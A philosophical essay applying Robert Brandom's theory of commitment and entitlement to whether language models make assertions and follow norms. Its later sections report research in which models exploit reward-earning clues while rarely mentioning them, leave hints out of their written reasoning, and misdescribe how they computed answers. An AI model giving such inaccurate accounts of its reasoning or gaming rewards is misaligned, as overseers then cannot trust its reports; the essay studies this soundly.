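
Behavioural tests can show that a language model keeps to a claim, but not that it has to answer for it. Robert Brandom proposed in "Asserting" (1983) that a remark is a claim only if the speaker has to answer for it, and he developed this into a theory of language and thought in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Sellars had held that to call a state knowledge is to place it in a space of reasons, and Brandom tried to say what people must do to have a place there.

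Someone who asserts something takes on a responsibility to justify it if she is given good reason to. She also licenses her listeners to repeat it, to draw conclusions from it, and to refer challengers back to her. Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, describes this as using one's authority to make oneself responsible. In his terms, the speaker undertakes a commitment, and her right to it is an entitlement. Following a conversation means keeping score of each speaker's commitments and entitlements.

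### The score after four remarks

Suppose Nora says at Sunday dinner that the last train leaves at 11:40. Her friend Leo, who takes the same train, says that they can both stay until 11:15. The host tells them that the last train on Sundays leaves at 11:10. Nora realises that she read the weekday column of the timetable and takes back what she said. The table shows the score that Leo should keep.

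| Remark | Nora | Leo | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora claims that the train leaves at 11:40 | Committed to 11:40, and entitled | Free to rely on her claim | No change |
| Leo concludes that they can stay until 11:15 | Committed to 11:40, and entitled | Committed to 11:40 and to his conclusion, and entitled through Nora | No change |
| The host challenges Nora by claiming that it leaves at 11:10 | Committed to 11:40, with her entitlement in doubt | Committed to both claims, with his entitlement in doubt | Committed to 11:10, and entitled |
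| Nora withdraws her claim | Committed to having misread the timetable, and no longer to 11:40 | Committed to both claims, but not entitled | Committed to 11:10, and entitled |

Nora starts out entitled because nobody has a reason to doubt her. If speakers had to defend every claim before it counted, they would have to defend each defence too, without end. The host's challenge is also a claim, so the host must be ready to defend it. When Nora gives way, Leo can no longer refer challengers to her. His own commitments remain because he has taken nothing back, but he ought to give them up or find another source.

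Brandom thinks that each person keeps a score for everyone, that the scores can differ, and that none of them is official. After the first remark, Leo could have said that Nora knew when the train left. The host could not, because on Brandom's account anyone who says that Nora knows something attributes a commitment to her, attributes an entitlement to her, and takes on the same commitment himself. These three acts correspond to the belief, justification and truth of the traditional analysis of knowledge.

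The score also gives Brandom a way to define entailment. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Let Inc(p) be the set of claims incompatible with p. Then p entails q if

Inc(q) ⊆ Inc(p),

which means that everything incompatible with q is incompatible with p. For example, every claim that is incompatible with the train's leaving before midnight is also incompatible with its leaving at 11:40. The reverse is not true. "It leaves at 11:10" is incompatible with "It leaves at 11:40" but not with "It leaves before midnight". So the first claim about the train entails the second, and the second does not entail the first.

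### Whether a belief is a commitment

Sellars had left room for the view that a belief is a stored item and only knowledge is a standing. Brandom argues that belief is a standing too, because a believer commits herself to more than she is thinking. He takes an example from Wittgenstein. A woman asks a friend to show the children a game, and the friend teaches them to gamble with dice. The woman says she did not mean that sort of game, and she is right, although she had not thought of dice. Brandom thinks beliefs likewise set a standard. If Nora believes the train leaves at 11:40 and it leaves at 11:10, she is wrong, whatever she feels or does about it.

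A representationalist can accept that beliefs have a standard of correctness but explain it differently from Brandom. On Millikan's account, a state is mistaken when it fails to do what selection or learning shaped it to do, whether or not anyone holds the believer responsible. Brandom praises her account of the simpler kind of correctness that applies to animals and other goal-seeking systems. His case for treating human beliefs as commitments therefore rests on a further claim, that a belief with the content of a sentence must be able to serve as a reason and to need one itself.

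Liars also raise a difficulty. A liar who tells Leo that the last train leaves at midnight has the same commitment as an honest person who makes the same mistake, but he does not believe what he says. Brandom allows for this by holding that only sincere assertions express beliefs. But sincerity is hard to explain without mentioning what the speaker is ready to think and do when nobody is listening. That brings back dispositions, so scorekeeping seems to be a better theory of claims than of beliefs.

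### From labels to descriptions

Brandom asks his readers to imagine a wand whose handle lights up when it points at something "grivey". The wand's owner discovers that speakers, doorknobs and cats are grivey, and that microphones, window shades and dogs are not. She can now apply the word without error, but she doesn't know what she has learned about cats. Similarly, someone clearing an attic full of boxes with red, yellow and green stickers learns little from the stickers until he finds out that red means "throw away", green means "keep" and yellow means "decide later". Brandom concludes that a word describes something, rather than merely labeling it, only if something follows from applying it.

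Two sentences can be appropriate in the same circumstances and still differ in meaning, so knowing when to apply a word is not enough to know what it means. Brandom's example is "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". A speaker in a position to say one is in a position to say the other, but only the first implies that he will live to finish the book.

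Brandom's parrot can feel and responds reliably to red things, but unlike a person, it cannot use "That's red" as a premise. Brandom calls the ability to use a claim as a premise sapience, and distinguishes it from sentience, the ability to feel. His essay *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes* adds that whether a reliable responder can feel makes no essential difference to Sellars' account of knowledge, since feeling does not turn a label into a description.

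Brandom thinks that a creature reaches a higher grade of sapience when it can consider a claim without making it. A dog might learn to look in the drawer when a red light comes on. A creature that understands "If the red light is on, there is a biscuit in the drawer" can accept this when the light is off, and does not rush to the drawer on hearing it. In 2018, Brandom said that we did not yet know which animals can describe things, and he accused AI researchers of overestimating what they had built because they did not distinguish these grades. Current language models handle conditional sentences fluently, so anyone who denies that they are sapient needs a reason other than failure to handle conditionals.

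### Why regular behaviour is not enough

Brandom has such a reason in his argument against what he calls regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way. The argument comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Suppose that Leo has only ever added numbers below 57, and has always given their sum. His answers fit the rule for addition, but they also fit the rule

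x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Now someone asks him for 68 plus 57. He should answer 125 under the rule for addition and 5 under the other rule. Infinitely many other rules also fit his past answers. Any answer he gives will continue some regularity, so if rules were only regularities, he could not make a mistake.

*Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020) explains that asking what Leo would say about sums he has not yet met does not solve the problem, because a list of what someone would do does not specify when he would be breaking the rule. If Leo tends to forget to carry, he is disposed to answer 115, and a rule based on his dispositions would make 115 the correct answer.

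Brandom's solution brings in other people. He imagines a community that beats anyone who enters a certain hut without showing a leaf from a certain tree. By beating the intruder, they treat what he did as wrong. But they might beat someone by mistake, and the pattern of their beatings fits endlessly many rules, just as Leo's sums did. Brandom accepts this. He points out that a penalty can also be the loss of a right, such as the right to attend a festival, and he does not think anyone can fully explain norms without mentioning other norms.

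*Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls this chapter one of the most unsatisfactory in Brandom's book, and a reader who hoped to learn how norms arise from plain behaviour will probably agree. His argument against regularism is stronger than the theory he puts in its place. One can accept that regular behaviour does not make anything correct without accepting that a community's attitudes do.

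### Whether language models follow norms

Supporters of Brandom's account disagree about language models. In *Sapience without sentience* (2026), Ryan Simonelli takes an inferentialist approach to them and argues that understanding may be possible without sentience. For an inferentialist, if grasping a concept is knowing how to use a word in reasoning, and feeling contributes nothing to that, then a system that has mastered the reasoning has the concept. Human writing also records what people infer from what, so a system might learn reasoning from a vast collection of it.

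The weak point in this argument is Brandom's requirement that some words connect with perception. A model that has processed only text has never responded to anything green. Defenders of the argument can reply that the model inherits the connection from the people who wrote the text, or they can point to models that accept images, and neither reply requires the model to feel anything.

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" takes the opposite view. According to Sambrotta's commentary on it (2026), the paper argues that models behave in accordance with patterns of inference but follow no norms of inference, because they have learned only which words tend to occur together. A child learns differently, because when her parents correct her, they treat her as having committed herself to something and as having to put it right. Fine-tuning also involves correction, but on this view it only adjusts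 a system until it reproduces certain regularities.

That description of training seems too narrow. People who rate a model's answers favour those that are true and well argued, and developers also use programs that check whether a proof is valid or code works. A teacher marks homework by the same standards. Training changes only the numbers in a model, just as a teacher's corrections change only a pupil's brain. Anyone who argues that statistics rule out norms in models has to explain why biology does not rule them out in pupils.

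The corrector's attitude is a better candidate for a difference in kind. A father who says "No, that's a cow" treats his daughter as someone who has made a mistake, and he expects her to correct him one day. A person who clicks on the better of two answers need not think that the model has claimed anything. But parents talk to babies as if they were speakers long before they are. And if the attitude is what matters, an unchanged model could start to follow norms merely because its raters began to hold it responsible for what it says.

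Brandom can accept some of this, since he thinks that the community decides when a child is answerable for what she says. But he takes from Hegel the idea that people make each other responsible through mutual recognition, so a speaker must also hold others to account. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses this idea to identify what models lack. Their output can prompt readers to keep score, but the models keep no score themselves. Chatbots do sometimes point out that a user has contradicted himself, which is what a scorekeeper would do. A critic will say that this is only more regular behaviour, but the same objection applies to Leo, whose behaviour also fits endlessly many rules. We credit Leo with following the usual ones because he lives among people who hold him to them.

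One remaining practical difference is that a chatbot's commitments, if it has any, often last only as long as a conversation. If Leo withdraws a claim while talking to Nora, he should not repeat it to the host ten minutes later. A chatbot that gives up a claim in one conversation may well make it again in the next, unless its developers have given it a record that it consults.

### Who asserts what a chatbot writes

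When John says that a traffic light is red, his listeners can infer from what he said that drivers facing the light should stop. They can also infer, from the fact that he said it, that he had a clear view. Brandom counts John's statement as testimony, but a parrot's squawk as only a signal, like a photocell's. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is more like testimony or a signal, and several have proposed something in between.

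Chatbots might make assertions by proxy, as Philip Nickel proposed for artificial speech in 2013. When a recorded voice at a station announces that the last train leaves at 11:10, the railway company has made a claim, and passengers can complain to it. A Canadian tribunal reasoned similarly in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him.

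According to Sambrotta, "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" rejects assertion by proxy as an account of ordinary conversations with language models, because nobody in particular vouches for the content. Someone who asks a general chatbot when Napoleon died cannot easily say who has told him the answer. The developer has usually warned him that the chatbot makes mistakes, and the people who wrote the training text do not know that he asked. Assertion by proxy is therefore a poor explanation of most chatbots, though it works well for the airline's.

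Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne suggested in 2024 that chatbots make proto-assertions. They compare chatbots to young children, who can do some but not all of what an asserter does. The objection is that a child partly grasps the norms for reasoning, whereas a model responds to norms of another kind. This objection repeats the claim that models learn only which words go together. If a model draws conclusions from what it has said, keeps to it under pressure and retracts it when shown it is wrong, then it is reasonable to say that the model partly grasps the norms. What it would need to grasp them fully remains an open question.

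In 2023, Fintan Mallory defended a third proposal, that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in make-believe. It draws on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which children playing in a wood may treat every tree stump as a bear, and there are then facts about how many bears are in the game. A chatbot's answers might similarly be props in a game in which someone is speaking. This fits companion chatbots, but it fits less well when someone asks for the safe dose of a medicine and takes it, because she is not pretending to believe the answer. Mallory can reply that people also learn real facts from games, as pilots do from simulators.

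Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye go further in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* (2025), arguing that a chatbot's words mean nothing because it lacks the intentions that would give them meaning. They hold that readers can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from those words. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that whether a model has said anything when it answers "The capital of France is Paris" depends on the framework used. Even if the model has no beliefs or intentions, readers can draw inferences from its answer, and it adjusts when they challenge it. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, thinks debates about whether models refer to things leave a more important question open, since a model could refer to Paris and still say false or unstable things about it. He therefore uses Brandom's ideas to shift the focus from reference to accountability.

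The most useful criterion is Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn's 2023 proposal that a system can assert only if its output has the function of describing how things are and the people it deals with can sanction it. They thought that a model trained only to predict text fails the first condition, and that a model further trained for correctness may meet it but still fails the second. Whether it fails the second depends on what counts as a sanction. For Brandom, the basic penalty for careless claims is that other people stop taking one's word. Users do stop trusting chatbots, but people also stop trusting a clock that is always wrong, so to count as a sanction, the loss of trust would presumably have to matter to the system, or at least change what it says.

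Sambrotta holds that even a system that met both conditions would not assert anything unless it responded to norms of inference as norms. He calls the outputs of present models degenerate speech acts. They have the form of assertions, but nobody has undertaken the commitment, just as a wedding ceremony doesn't marry a couple if the person conducting it has no authority to marry them. The comparison is a little misleading, because the ceremony fails due to facts about that person's office that anyone can look up, while no similar register lists who may make claims.

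### Whether a model stands by its reasons

If a model can be answerable, it should change what it says when the reasons it gave turn out to be bad. Brandom takes from Kant the idea that a thinker who takes on a new commitment should find reasons for it, draw out its consequences, and give up whatever is incompatible with it. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (2026), Muhammad used a standard of this kind to examine one short answer from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends.

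Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments. He tested it by having the model discuss the subject in more morally loaded words, then telling it to suppose that researchers had found something that conflicted with one of its premises. The model remained coherent and could discuss how it might revise its view, but it did not clearly take back what it had said. He concluded that people can use such explanations as tools in reasoning, but that the model is not yet clearly a participant in that reasoning.

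This shows how one might turn Brandom's account into a test, but it is very weak evidence about models. Muhammad examined one answer to one question, and he judged for himself whether a withdrawal was clean enough. A supposed finding also gives the model less reason to withdraw than a real one. He had no human comparison either. In a study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about a brother and sister who slept together once, secretly and without harm. Many of those who condemned it gave reasons that the story ruled out, and they still condemned it after admitting that those reasons failed.

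### What moved the answer

A model might defend its reasons well even though they had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. This made the models more likely to choose A on new questions, including when it was wrong. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, and only one mentioned the pattern.

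Those models were not trained to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that were, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another was data in the prompt that contained the answer. When the models switched to the hinted option, Claude acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time and R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint than when it mentioned it.

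Chen and colleagues also trained models in six settings where an irrelevant clue in the prompt pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to use the clue on more than 99 per cent of the questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2 per cent of the time.

These figures apply to questions that a model could answer without writing anything down. In August 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, repeated the experiment with clues that took several steps to decode. The models nearly always worked through the clue in their written reasoning, because they could not use it otherwise. So a model's written reasoning is a better guide to what influenced its answer when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer.

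Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models contradict themselves, a failing that matters more to Brandom. They asked models whether one thing was larger or later than another, and then, in a separate conversation, whether the second was larger or later than the first. Sometimes a model said yes to both and gave plausible reasons each time. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was very consistent in what it claimed but poor at reporting what had influenced it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have quite different rates.

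Brandom's scorekeeping requires a speaker to defend what she claims, not to know what caused her to claim it, so she can justify an answer while being wrong about how she reached it. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the total, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation fully justifies the answer but is a false report of what the model did. "I carried the 1" is also a further claim, and the model has no good defence of it.

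### People who give the wrong reasons

People also misreport what influenced them. In a study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Psychologists call such explanations confabulation. The speaker makes up a plausible reason without noticing, which is different from lying.

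This does not make the models' record as good as ours. Shoppers do not usually think of position as a reason to buy something, and may never have noticed it. The professor's opinion, however, was written in the prompt. A closer comparison would be a student who changes an answer after seeing a neighbour's paper, then explains the new answer without mentioning the paper. We would suspect that student of hiding something. Nobody can yet say with confidence whether a model that leaves out a hint is more like the student or the shoppers.

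Two experiments allow a more direct comparison. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but sometimes they secretly handed over the rejected one instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

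Lindsey ran a similar experiment on Claude in 2025. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation about a crooked painting, and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said it was an accident. But when he also added the activations for "bread" to its earlier processing, Claude more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Claude apparently judged whether the word was its own partly by checking its earlier processing. Lindsey found that abilities of this kind were unreliable, and the invented reasons were no better than those given by the people holding the wrong photograph.
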